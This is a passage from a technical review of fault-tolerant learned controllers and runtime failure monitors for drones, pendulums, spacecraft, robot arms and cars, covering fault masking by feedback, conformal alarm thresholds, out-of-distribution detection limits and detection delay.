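A different approach replaces both the diagnosis and the controller with a single network. *End-to-End Deep Fault Tolerant Control* (Baimukashev, Rakhim and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a pendulum that two motor-driven wheels keep upright. Six sensors measure its angles and speeds. The network is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier inputs. It receives the last ten readings of each sensor, covering a tenth of a second, and outputs the motor currents directly. It has no output that indicates whether a sensor has failed.

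The training data came from a simulator, in which a conventional controller with correct measurements produced 4,500 four-second runs. The researchers added 9,000 copies in which one sensor broke partway through. A broken angle sensor froze at its last value or switched to zero or another constant, while a broken speed sensor read zero. The network had to reproduce the commands that the conventional controller had given with correct measurements. An earlier version, which used one recurrent block for all six sensors, learned to rely mainly on the pendulum's speed and oscillated when a speed sensor failed, so the researchers gave each sensor its own block.

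In 500 simulated comparisons, Baimukashev and colleagues scored each run by its deviations and control effort. Lower scores are better, and the conventional controller without faults is set at 1. The fault-tolerant network averaged 1.08 without a fault and 1.10 with one, while an ordinary network averaged 1.07 and 2.25. On the real pendulum, a broken angle sensor more than doubled the ordinary network's score but raised the fault-tolerant network's by about 2%. They report only one score for each hardware condition, and the ordinary network did slightly better with a broken wheel sensor than with no fault. Differences of a few per cent are therefore probably due to chance, but the ordinary network's increase with a broken angle sensor is too large for that.

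The network succeeds partly because readings from the five working sensors are still enough to determine the pendulum's state, which the researchers checked for each missing sensor. But the network gives no alarm when a sensor fails, so nobody knows to replace it, and the machine keeps running until a second one breaks.

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, let only one layer of the network change after a fault. They control a spacecraft that turns by speeding up or slowing down four internal wheels. A conventional controller provides most of the control, and a six-layer network adds corrections. They train the network on simulated disturbances and partial losses of wheel effectiveness, from light to severe.

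To choose which layer to adjust, the researchers simulated faults and disturbances from outside the training set. They made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and recorded how the spacecraft's pointing error changed. They call the mean change in error the layer's average causal effect, and they chose the layer with the lowest value, which was the fourth. In operation, the controller uses the pointing error to adjust only that layer's weights. Taheri and colleagues prove that the error then stays within a bound under several assumptions, including that suitable weights exist.

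The test was entirely in simulation. One wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness and another lost 75%, and the two faults overlapped briefly. Updating the fourth layer gave a smaller error than updating the first, the fifth or none. The comparison omits the last layer, which earlier methods usually update, so it does not show that the causal selection improves on common practice.

Taheri and colleagues also gave the conventional controller an imperfect fault estimate. The spacecraft pointed more accurately than with no estimate when the estimated loss was 40% and the true loss was 50%, but less accurately when the estimate was 45% and the true loss was 75%. Their theory requires the estimation error, divided by the estimated remaining effectiveness, to be smaller than the true loss. For the wheel with the 75% loss, this gives 0.30/0.55 = 0.55, which is below 0.75, so the condition appears to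 hold even though tracking got worse. This is possible because the theory guarantees only a lower upper bound on the error, and the actual error can increase while staying within that bound.

### How feedback hides a fault

Feedback corrects a deviation whatever its cause. Suppose a rotor must deliver 6 N to keep a drone level and can deliver 10 N when new, so its command is 60%. Wear then reduces the maximum force by 0.5 N a minute. The controller raises the command to 75% after four minutes, 86% after six and 100% after eight. The drone stays level for those eight minutes, but then the command cannot rise and the drone begins to tip.

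A monitor that only checks whether the drone is level would not raise an alarm during those eight minutes. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback makes a fault harder to detect by weakening its visible effect. A monitor that feeds the actual command into the plant model can detect the fault. After four minutes, the model predicts 7.5 N of thrust but the drone's motion indicates 6 N, a residual of 1.5 N.

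Adaptation can also remove this evidence. If the plant model keeps learning, its predictions adjust to the weakening rotor, and the residual may never reach the threshold. The solution is to monitor what the adaptation has changed. The design of O'Connell and colleagues represents each motor's effectiveness as a number that an alarm can use, whereas a shift in the weights of a hidden layer is much harder to interpret.

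A conventional autopilot hid a fault by compensating for it in February 1985, on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer right engine lost thrust at about 41,000 feet. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the autopilot held the wings almost level by turning the control wheel to the left, eventually by 22.9°, and the heading drifted only about 4°. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not have his hands on the wheel. When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries. The board found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, according to the findings reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February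 1985*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration now asks designers to consider this risk in its autopilot guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014). The guidance describes uneven ice buildup that forces the autopilot to hold a command close to its maximum authority, and recommends alerting the crew when ice begins to affect the system's performance. A learned controller could have a similar alarm, for instance whenever a command stays above 80% of its limit for several seconds. In the worn-rotor example, that alarm would come about three minutes before the drone tips.

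Making a controller adapt more aggressively to faults is risky. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) warns that a high learning rate can drive actuators to their limits. It also describes NASA and Boeing flight tests between 2006 and 2008, in which a neural network adapted the controls of a modified F-15B fighter. The network generally improved pitch control considerably under simulated structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from slight improvements to a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplified each other. A design change improved the results in 2009, but NASA concluded from the programme that the complexity and unpredictability of such controllers were serious concerns, especially for aircraft carrying people.

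### A gust or a weak motor

In the table of residuals, a gust and a broken propeller have the same pattern. If a motor is commanded to produce 6 N but its damaged propeller delivers only 3 N, the drone moves as it would if the propeller delivered the full 6 N and a gust pushed down on that arm with 3 N. In Stengel's equation for the plant, the gust is one of the disturbances w and the propeller damage is one of the properties p, but the controller receives only the measurements z.

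*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that unknown disturbances and faults both act on the residual part of the system. Many learned controllers don't separate the two. Emami and colleagues report that a common family of neural flight controllers combines all unknown effects into a single learned term, and Taheri and colleagues combine wheel faults and disturbances in the same way. This may be enough for steering over the next second, because the controller must apply the same extra force in either case. But deciding what to do next requires knowing the cause, since a gust will pass, while a damaged propeller is a reason to land.

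O'Connell and colleagues observed the confusion between air forces and motor failures in both directions. When they estimated motor effectiveness without a model of air forces, the method worked in hover but broke down in forward flight, because it attributed the air forces to the motors. They also tested an earlier version of Neural-Fly that learns air forces but has no term for motor failures. With an outer motor off, its mean position error was 74% higher than the standard controller's, because its adaptation corrected for the wrong cause.

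Changing the command can help tell the causes apart. If the controller raises the command from 6 N to 8 N, the half-effective motor falls short by 4 N instead of 3 N, whereas a steady gust still pushes with 3 N. O'Connell and colleagues therefore kept sending the failed motor its usual share of commands, so the program could keep checking it. The test is less reliable in gusty wind, because the wind's force may happen to change along with the command. The program can then collect more measurements, which takes time, or vary the commands more strongly, which disturbs the flight.

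### The fault list and the plant model

O'Connell and colleagues present their method as a way to handle failures that nobody foresaw at the design stage, but it can represent a fault only as a loss of effectiveness in one or more of the eight motors. Within that limit, it needs no examples of failure in training, and it does not have to identify whether a motor is weak because of its wiring, its bearings or its propeller. If a position sensor drifts, every diagnosis available to the program is wrong, and it may identify a healthy motor as faulty.

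The other two designs have narrower lists of faults. Baimukashev and colleagues consider only sudden faults in one sensor at a time, which excludes slow drift and a damaged cable that disables two sensors together. Taheri and colleagues assume that every wheel retains some of its effectiveness, which excludes a wheel that stops completely. Even a fault of a familiar type can be more severe than the training examples. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026), a trained model located damaged rotors in real flights and estimated how severe the damage was. It was reliable within the range of severities it was trained on, but it still needs to be validated on more severe breakages and new combinations of faults.

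All these methods also need a plant model that remains correct apart from the fault. O'Connell and colleagues need to know how each rotor's thrust moves the aircraft, and Taheri and colleagues assume they know the spacecraft's equations of motion. Baimukashev and colleagues do not give their network any equations, but the simulator that produced its training data contains them. If the pendulum's mass, length or springs change, they have to repeat the whole process, which took about 70 hours of simulation and 6 hours of training.

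An outdated model can make a working part look faulty. If someone hangs a parcel from one arm of a drone, that side sinks as if its motor had weakened, and the residual persists until the parcel is removed. But when the car drives in fog, its parts all behave as the model predicts, so the residuals stay close to zero and any alarm has to come from a monitor that does not depend on a list of broken parts.

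## Building a monitor for unforeseen conditions

A monitor for conditions such as fog can examine the images the network receives, the values inside the network, the commands it produces or the progress of the task. The designer turns one of these into a score and chooses a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.

### Two early designs

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, trained a network to predict when a drone's vision software would make mistakes. The drone flew through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. Its software estimated the distance to the trees, and a planner chose one of 78 possible paths, each 5 m long. To collect training data, the researchers added a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images, and treated its measurements as the truth. For each picture, they calculated the share of the 78 paths that the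 single-camera software had correctly classified as free or blocked.

The predictor learned from these figures to recognise difficult pictures, using each picture and the motion between successive pictures as inputs. It was a separate network that used nothing from inside the vision software, so it could reject a picture before the software had processed it. Zhang and Li, however, describe these input features as the controller's own.

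The researchers trained the predictor on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, taken in summer and winter. They discarded the images with the worst predictor scores and measured the distance error on the rest. The error was lower than when they selected images by the vision software's own uncertainty estimate. They repeated the test with two other vision programs. One was rather inaccurate, and its own uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance, but the separate predictor still worked.

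In the flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 m/s on a light tether. When the failure score rose above 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for a few seconds to get better pictures. It covered more than 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash, considerably farther than without the predictor.

Daftry and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth in flight, the same lack of a test oracle that Zhang and Li complain about. The drone changed course after each alarm, so nobody could tell whether it would otherwise have hit a tree and whether the alarm was justified. The pilot's interventions are a rough oracle for the whole system and reveal dangers that the predictor missed, but they do not give a false-alarm rate. On one flight, the predictor flagged open ground, which it had not encountered before. A monitor should notice this kind of unforeseen condition,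 but the vision software may have been working well there. The researchers could have checked afterwards if a stereo camera had recorded the flight.

The other early design looks for disagreement between networks. *Fault Tolerant Deep Neural Networks for Detection of Unrecognizable Situations* (Lussier, Schon, Rhazali and colleagues, 2018) proposed varying what several networks learn in order to recognise inputs that none of them has learned. Training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones. For example, on a clear road five networks might steer by 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2°, a standard deviation of 0.14°. On an unfamiliar image they might steer by −6°, 0°, 2°, 5° and 9°, a standard deviation of 5°.

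The monitor raises no alarm if all the networks make the same mistake, a form of common cause failure. Neither the paper's abstract nor Zhang and Li's review gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so they do not show how often this happened.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

A learned failure predictor needs examples of failure. Daftry and colleagues could collect thousands of them safely, because the vision software could misjudge a tree without the drone hitting it. Examples are harder to collect when a failure means a broken robot or an injured person. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, add that a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Their monitor, FIPER, learns only from successful attempts at a task.

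The first part of FIPER is a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from those in the successful runs. Two small networks receive the same input. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on inputs from the successful runs. The second network does this well for similar inputs and usually badly for very different ones, so the distance between the two outputs can serve as the score.

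Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For a picture of a clear road, the fixed network outputs (0.80, −0.30) and the trained one (0.79, −0.28). The score is

√(0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.02.

For a picture of fog, the outputs are (−0.50, 1.10) and (0.20, 0.60), and the score is

√(0.70² + 0.50²) = 0.86.

Römer and colleagues feed the two networks with features from inside the controller instead of raw pixels. They argue that unusual features are a better sign of failure than unusual pixels, and a few dozen runs are enough for training because the controller has already learned to extract the features. But in the fog example, the car's network could convert a grey picture into nearly the same features as an empty road, and the novelty score would then be low. A score based on raw pixels would probably rise in fog, but it would also rise after harmless changes such as a new billboard.

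Even a good novelty score doesn't show whether the controller can handle an unfamiliar input. Römer and colleagues tested an older method that groups familiar features into clusters and measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster. It raised a false alarm in 76% of the successful runs.

### Checking the commands

Many recent robot controllers are generative, meaning they can produce different movements from the same picture. Each movement is a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries out only the first part before the controller plans again. If the controller plans 16 actions and the robot performs eight, the next plan overlaps with the remaining eight, and a monitor can check whether the two plans agree.

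*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes a monitor called Sentinel that uses this overlap. Agia and his colleagues first published Sentinel in 2024. Because the plans are partly random, comparing one old plan with one new plan would be unreliable. Sentinel instead compares the whole range of plans the controller might produce at one moment with the range it might produce at the next, by calculating a statistical distance between them where they overlap in time. If most plans lead left around an obstacle at one moment and right at the next, the distance is large, and the robot may hit the obstacle. Agia calls this check STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

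A robot can also fail while its plans agree, for instance by standing still or drifting steadily away from the task. Sentinel therefore has a second check, which uses a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run and a description of the task. This check is slower, but Agia argues that a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than one that is moving erratically.

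FIPER's second score also uses the commands, but it measures how the possible plans spread out at a single moment. Standard deviation would be a poor measure of this, because it can be large when a robot has two equally good ways around an obstacle. Suppose the controller generates eight plans for the sideways position of a robot's hand. If four lead to −4 cm and four to +4 cm, the standard deviation is 4 cm. If the eight positions are instead spread evenly from −3.5 cm to +3.5 cm, the standard deviation is only 2.3 cm, although the plans don't cluster around any position.

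Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. They divide the range of positions into bins and calculate

−Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of plans in each bin (the base of the logarithm only changes the unit). With half of the plans in each of two bins, the entropy is 1 bit. With one plan in each of eight bins, it is 3 bits. The entropy is therefore higher in the situation where the controller is undecided. STAC has more difficulty with tasks that allow several solutions, because its score also tends to rise when the controller settles on one of them.

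FIPER adds up the novelty and entropy scores separately over a window of recent steps, so that one unusual image does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. A long window slows the response. In the car, a window of eight frames would take up 0.8 s of the 0.83 s available for detection.

None of the checks on behaviour would help much in the fog example. The car's network outputs a single command, so there is no range of plans to examine. Even a generative controller might treat fog as an empty road and produce the same plan every time, to hold the car's speed. The plans would then be consistent by STAC's measure, their entropy would be low, and the car would make normal progress until the lorry appeared. FIPER would raise no alarm however unusual the picture was, because it needs both scores to be high.

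### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a threshold that limits false alarms, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs. The designer calculates the monitor's scores for each run, notes the highest and sorts the 99 maximum scores from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the score at position

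(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95,

so it is the 95th smallest. If the result is not a whole number, the designer rounds it up.

This works because, if a new successful run resembles the 99 calibration runs, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the maximum scores are sorted. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five positions, which has a probability of 5%. Statisticians call the required resemblance exchangeability, meaning that the 100 runs were equally likely to occur in any order.

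The calculation uses one maximum per run because a run contains many chances for a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each step and 100 independent steps, 99.4% of successful runs would contain at least one false alarm.

The number of calibration runs limits how low the guaranteed rate can be. With ten runs, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11, or about 9%, when the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and one of 1% needs at least 99. The guaranteed rate is an average over all the sets of runs that the designer might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the true rate for a 5% target would usually be between 2% and 10%.

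The guarantee covers only successful runs. A monitor that assigned random scores would also satisfy it but would detect just 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues make the same point about their proof for FIPER, which limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. Proving a limit on missed failures would require examples of failure, which they chose not to use.

For the car, 99 drives in clear weather would justify a limit on false alarms during further clear-weather drives. The guarantee doesn't apply in fog, where the monitor might raise an alarm on every drive, including those the car could complete safely. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the monitor might also miss every dangerous drive without violating it.

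### How well the monitors performed

Agia reports that Sentinel detected more than 97% of the failures of diffusion controllers, which gradually turn random noise into a plan. The tests included closing a box and covering an object in simulation, and pushing a chair with real robots. This detection rate should be judged together with the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm in every run detects 100% of failures.

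Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with STAC, leaving out Sentinel's progress check, on five tasks. They changed the conditions in some runs, for example by resizing the blocks or twisting the rope. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. The alarm time is a percentage of the maximum run length, averaged over the detected failures. A dash means the monitor classified fewer than 40% of either the failures or the successes correctly, so its alarm time has little meaning.

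| Task | STAC accuracy | STAC alarm time | FIPER accuracy | FIPER alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 48% | – | 66% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 66% | – | 73% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 71% | 52% | 71% | 32% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 67% | 44% | 85% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 88% | 30% | 96% | 27% |

FIPER was at least as accurate on every task and raised the alarm earlier wherever the comparison is meaningful. Römer and colleagues chose each monitor's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

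The alarm times are percentages of the maximum run length, so they do not show how long before the failure, if at all, an alarm came. If a run may last 60 seconds, an alarm at 30% comes after 18 seconds, but the robot could have dropped the block at second 17 or second 50. To compare an alarm with the detection deadline, the researchers would also need to record when the failure became unavoidable.

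Run length can also make alarm times misleading. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. A score that accumulates over the whole run therefore ends higher in failed runs, even if it rises at the same rate. Römer and colleagues found that such scores could improve accuracy but detected failures much later. Their sliding window avoids this problem.

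FIPER's results depend heavily on the threshold and on how the monitor combines its two scores:

| Threshold | Alarm if | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value, set from each run's maximum | both scores are high | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band that changes during the run | both scores are high | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate value for each step | both scores are high | 91% | 35% | 30% |
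| One value, set from each run's maximum | either score is high | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Band that changes during the run | either score is high | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Separate value for each step | either score is high | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues emphasise the version that detects 91% of failures, which is also the version compared with STAC. Its thresholds limit false alarms at each step rather than over the whole run, so the guarantee does not apply. It raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. If one run in ten failed in operation, then out of 100 runs this version would detect about nine of the ten failures and interrupt about 32 of the 90 successful runs, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false.

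The guarantee does cover the first two versions in the table, but their false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% are well above the average target of 5.5% (Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%). One likely reason is that some of the successful test runs took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee excludes. Another is that they used the same runs to train the novelty score and to set its threshold. Training on those runs may have made their scores unusually low, which would make the threshold too low for new runs. The two real tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to guarantee any of the targets below 10%.

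### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) studied what happens when conditions change after calibration. It built on SAFE, a learned 2025 failure predictor for vision-language-action models. In SAFE, a small network converts the robot model's internal features into a risk score at each step. The network learns from both successful and failed runs, and conformal calibration on successful runs then sets the threshold for that score.

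The researchers' remedy, SAFECAST, adds runs under deliberately changed conditions to both the training and the calibration data. They placed distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the robot model on the task again. On the real robot, they also varied the background and the objects. They tested the detectors on tasks with further changes, including different lighting and starting positions.

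The results use a measure called F1. If precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures detected, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows averages over threshold settings from 10% to 90%. The last column is the score of a detector that raises an alarm in every run.

| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
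| Robot model π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved the score in all four tests. A second measure, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, also rose in all four, and the increase was statistically significant in three. Neither measure depends on when the alarm came.

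Few designers would accept a false-alarm rate anywhere near 90%, so the results at low settings are more useful. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not list the false-alarm rates, but for the simulated π0 test it is possible to estimate them. The model failed in 35.7% of the 2,406 test runs, and both detectors caught practically all of these failures. F1 then depends only on the false-alarm rate r:

F1 = 2 × 0.357 / (2 × 0.357 + 0.643 × r).

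With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, SAFE had an F1 of 0.845, which gives a false-alarm rate r of about 20%. SAFECAST had an F1 of 0.914, which gives about 10%. For a target of 10%, the same calculation gives about 27% for SAFE and 13% for SAFECAST. Under the changed conditions, SAFE's false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was about four times the intended rate, and SAFECAST removed about two thirds of the excess.

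On the real robot with π0, the main problem was missed failures. About 58% of the test runs failed. At the 5% setting, SAFE had an F1 of 0.15, so it detected fewer than about one failure in ten, provided its alarms were at least as reliable as random guesses. SAFECAST had an F1 of 0.24, or roughly one failure in seven. Adding changed conditions to the training data worked better on its own, with an F1 of 0.41, or a little over a quarter of the failures. The changed conditions may have caused the low detection rate, but the data were also scarce, with 44 runs for training SAFE and only 14 successful runs for setting the threshold.

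More data from a simulator seemed to help. A failure predictor trained in simulation, with real runs used only to set the threshold, had an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for a predictor that used only real runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues point out that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee, because new conditions can still differ from the ones they added. They expect detection to get worse under changes that their data do not represent. Including more kinds of change is not a simple solution either. In further simulated tests, they replaced the distracting objects and simple rewordings with a mix of different lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures. The resulting detectors generally had lower F1 scores than the original SAFECAST, although the second measure improved for π0.

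## Why environmental failures are missed or caught too late

The monitors described so far missed some failures and interrupted many runs that would have succeeded. Better engineering may remove some of these mistakes. Others would remain with any network and any threshold, because the information the monitor needs is missing from its training data or from the image, or accumulates too slowly.

### Learning from familiar inputs only

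A monitor for unforeseen conditions has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, although its training data contain only familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm can learn to do this. They treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs as random draws from two different distributions, which are mixed in unknown proportions during operation. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error rate for every pair of distributions that might occur.

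If any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions might occur, telling them apart is not learnable, because the two may overlap. Suppose 60% of the car's familiar pictures show blue sky and 40% are plain grey, while in fog half are plain grey and half are white. The detector must classify plain grey pictures as either familiar or unfamiliar. If a share α of the pictures in operation come from fog, classifying grey as familiar gives an error rate of 0.5α, and classifying it as unfamiliar gives 0.4(1 − α). The first choice is better when α is below about 44%, and the second when it is higher. The training data contain no fog, so the detector cannot learn from them what α is or that fog can look plain grey, even if more clear-weather driving is added.

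Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable case must satisfy:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

In the example, both errors on the right are zero, since a detector can accept everything or reject everything. But when α is 50%, the lowest error on the mixture is 20%, so the condition fails.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of pictures, but with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, that number has about seven million digits. No training set can cover a noticeable share of those pictures.

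The results are more encouraging when fewer situations are possible. With finitely many familiar distributions and bounded inputs, the task is learnable exactly when a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might come with them. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for the probability that a familiar input ranks above an unfamiliar one. This measure uses no threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the limits.

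Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the necessary amount of training data vary from case to case. They showed that even then, detection is not always learnable when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if there is a gap between the two, meaning that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the two distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

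The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. Suppose each feature of a picture varies over 60 units and τ is 5, so one example covers 10 units. With one feature, six well-placed examples cover the whole range. With ten features, if distance is measured by the largest difference in any one feature, covering the whole range takes 6¹⁰ examples, or about 60 million.

Fog probably leaves no such gap, because the images change gradually as visibility falls from 2 km to 50 m. However, these impossibility theorems concern detectors that must recognise unfamiliar conditions without examples. Once someone has thought of fog, engineers can record it and train an ordinary classifier to recognise it, so the theorems no longer apply. The lack of examples is therefore a good explanation for failures in conditions that nobody foresaw, but a weak one for failures in fog.

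### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Even a perfect novelty detector could be a poor safety monitor. Suppose a network processes 1,000 pictures, with these results:

| Picture | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 873 | 27 |
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 |

A perfect novelty detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar pictures, including 80 that the network got right. It misses 27 of the network's 47 errors because those 27 are on familiar pictures.

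*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In its experiments on widely used datasets, comparing monitors by how well they detected novelty did not identify the one that caught errors best.

Roads often present a network with unfamiliar but harmless inputs. A network trained only on grey asphalt may steer well on red asphalt, because the lane markings look the same. Familiar-looking inputs can also be dangerous. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain images that the trained network misclassifies, so a monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data will accept those images too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based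 aircraft landing, uses the term "model scope" for the inputs on which a network is acceptably accurate, regardless of how closely they resemble the training data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a case that checks on both the picture and the output could miss. The picture looks valid and the network produces a confident number, but the internal features that the number should depend on are absent. The proposed monitor looks for those features and discards the prediction if they are missing. This suits a landing, where an aircraft on final approach should have a runway in view. It is harder to apply to the car in fog, because a lorry's features are also absent when the road is empty.

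A wrong prediction is not necessarily dangerous. If a car's network mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry, the car still steers around it. An error of 2 m in the distance to the vehicle ahead may be harmless at 80 m but serious at 5 m. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should consider how competently the whole robot operates in unfamiliar conditions, as well as how its learned parts perform in isolation.

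This is a better target, but a monitor can learn it only from examples of errors and of what the machine did next. Novelty detection doesn't need such examples, so designers use it even though novelty is a poor indicator of danger.

### Different scenes with the same picture

Sometimes the camera image does not contain the information needed to detect an obstacle. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If a dark lorry 50 m away keeps 5% of its contrast, one at 100 m keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels, so the lorry at 100 m changes its part of the image by less than one level. The image is then practically identical to one of an empty road, and training cannot enable a network to tell the two apart reliably.

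The same picture does show how far the camera can see, for instance from the distance at which the lane markings disappear. If the designers thought of measuring visibility, a monitor can therefore detect the fog and make the car slow down, even though it cannot detect a lorry hidden in the fog.

Combining several sensors gives a monitor more to compare. As with copies of a controller, a disagreement between two sensors does not show which is wrong, and a third can settle it only if at most one is faulty. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, studied how many faults a monitor can identify by testing whether the parts of a perception system agree. They build on the classical theory of computers that test one another, in which identifying up to k faulty parts from their mutual tests requires at least 2k + 1 parts, so identifying two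 requires at least five.

That calculation assumes a limit on the number of simultaneous faults, and fog can easily cause more. Say the car has two cameras and a radar, and both cameras miss the lorry while the radar detects it. A monitor designed for at most one fault flags the radar as wrong because the two cameras agree. Adding two more cameras would give the wrong answer a majority of four to one. This is a common cause failure, and the remedy is a sensor that fails under different conditions.

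The car can slow down when its sensors disagree, even if it can't determine which one is right. But if it did this for every disagreement, it would slow down often, and some of those slowdowns could be false alarms.

### Rarer false alarms take longer to raise

One suspicious frame is weak evidence, so a monitor usually collects evidence over several frames. For each frame, a standard method calculates how probable the monitor's score would be if conditions had changed and how probable it would be if they were normal. It divides the first probability by the second and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

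Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out the shortest delay that any such procedure can achieve in the worst case when false alarms are rare:

delay in frames ≈ ln(frames between false alarms) / information per frame.

The information per frame is how much each frame raises the total, on average, after conditions change, measured in units called nats. If the score is normally distributed and the change shifts its mean by d standard deviations, each frame provides an average of d²/2 nats. A faint shift of 0.45 standard deviations provides about 0.1 nats per frame.

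Suppose the designer allows one false alarm per 100 hours. At ten frames a second, that is one per 3.6 million frames, and ln(3,600,000) = 15.1. With 0.1 nats per frame, the alarm takes

15.1 / 0.1 = 151 frames,

or 15 s, during which the car travels 302 m at 20 m/s. The deadline in the fog example was about eight frames.

More frequent false alarms buy surprisingly little time, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of their spacing:

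| Time between false alarms | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 64 frames | 128 m |
| 1 hour | 105 frames | 210 m |
| 100 hours | 151 frames | 302 m |
| 1,000 hours | 174 frames | 348 m |

Even with one false alarm per minute, the car would travel 128 m before the monitor raised a real alarm. To meet the eight-frame deadline with one false alarm per 100 hours, the monitor needs 15.1/8 = 1.9 nats per frame, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations. A better score or an additional sensor therefore helps far more than a lower threshold.

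The formula assumes that frames are independent and that the exact shift is known in advance, and neither assumption is realistic here. Ten pictures taken within a second are nearly identical, so the later ones add less information than the formula assumes. Nobody knows in advance what shift an unforeseen condition will cause, and a monitor that has to allow for many possible shifts generally takes longer to detect one. The real delay could be considerably longer than 151 frames.

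The comparison with eight frames also assumes that the change begins when the lorry comes into view, as it might if the car enters a dense fog bank just before reaching the lorry. If the car has already driven 400 m through light fog, even the slow monitor has probably raised its alarm in time.

### When most alarms are false

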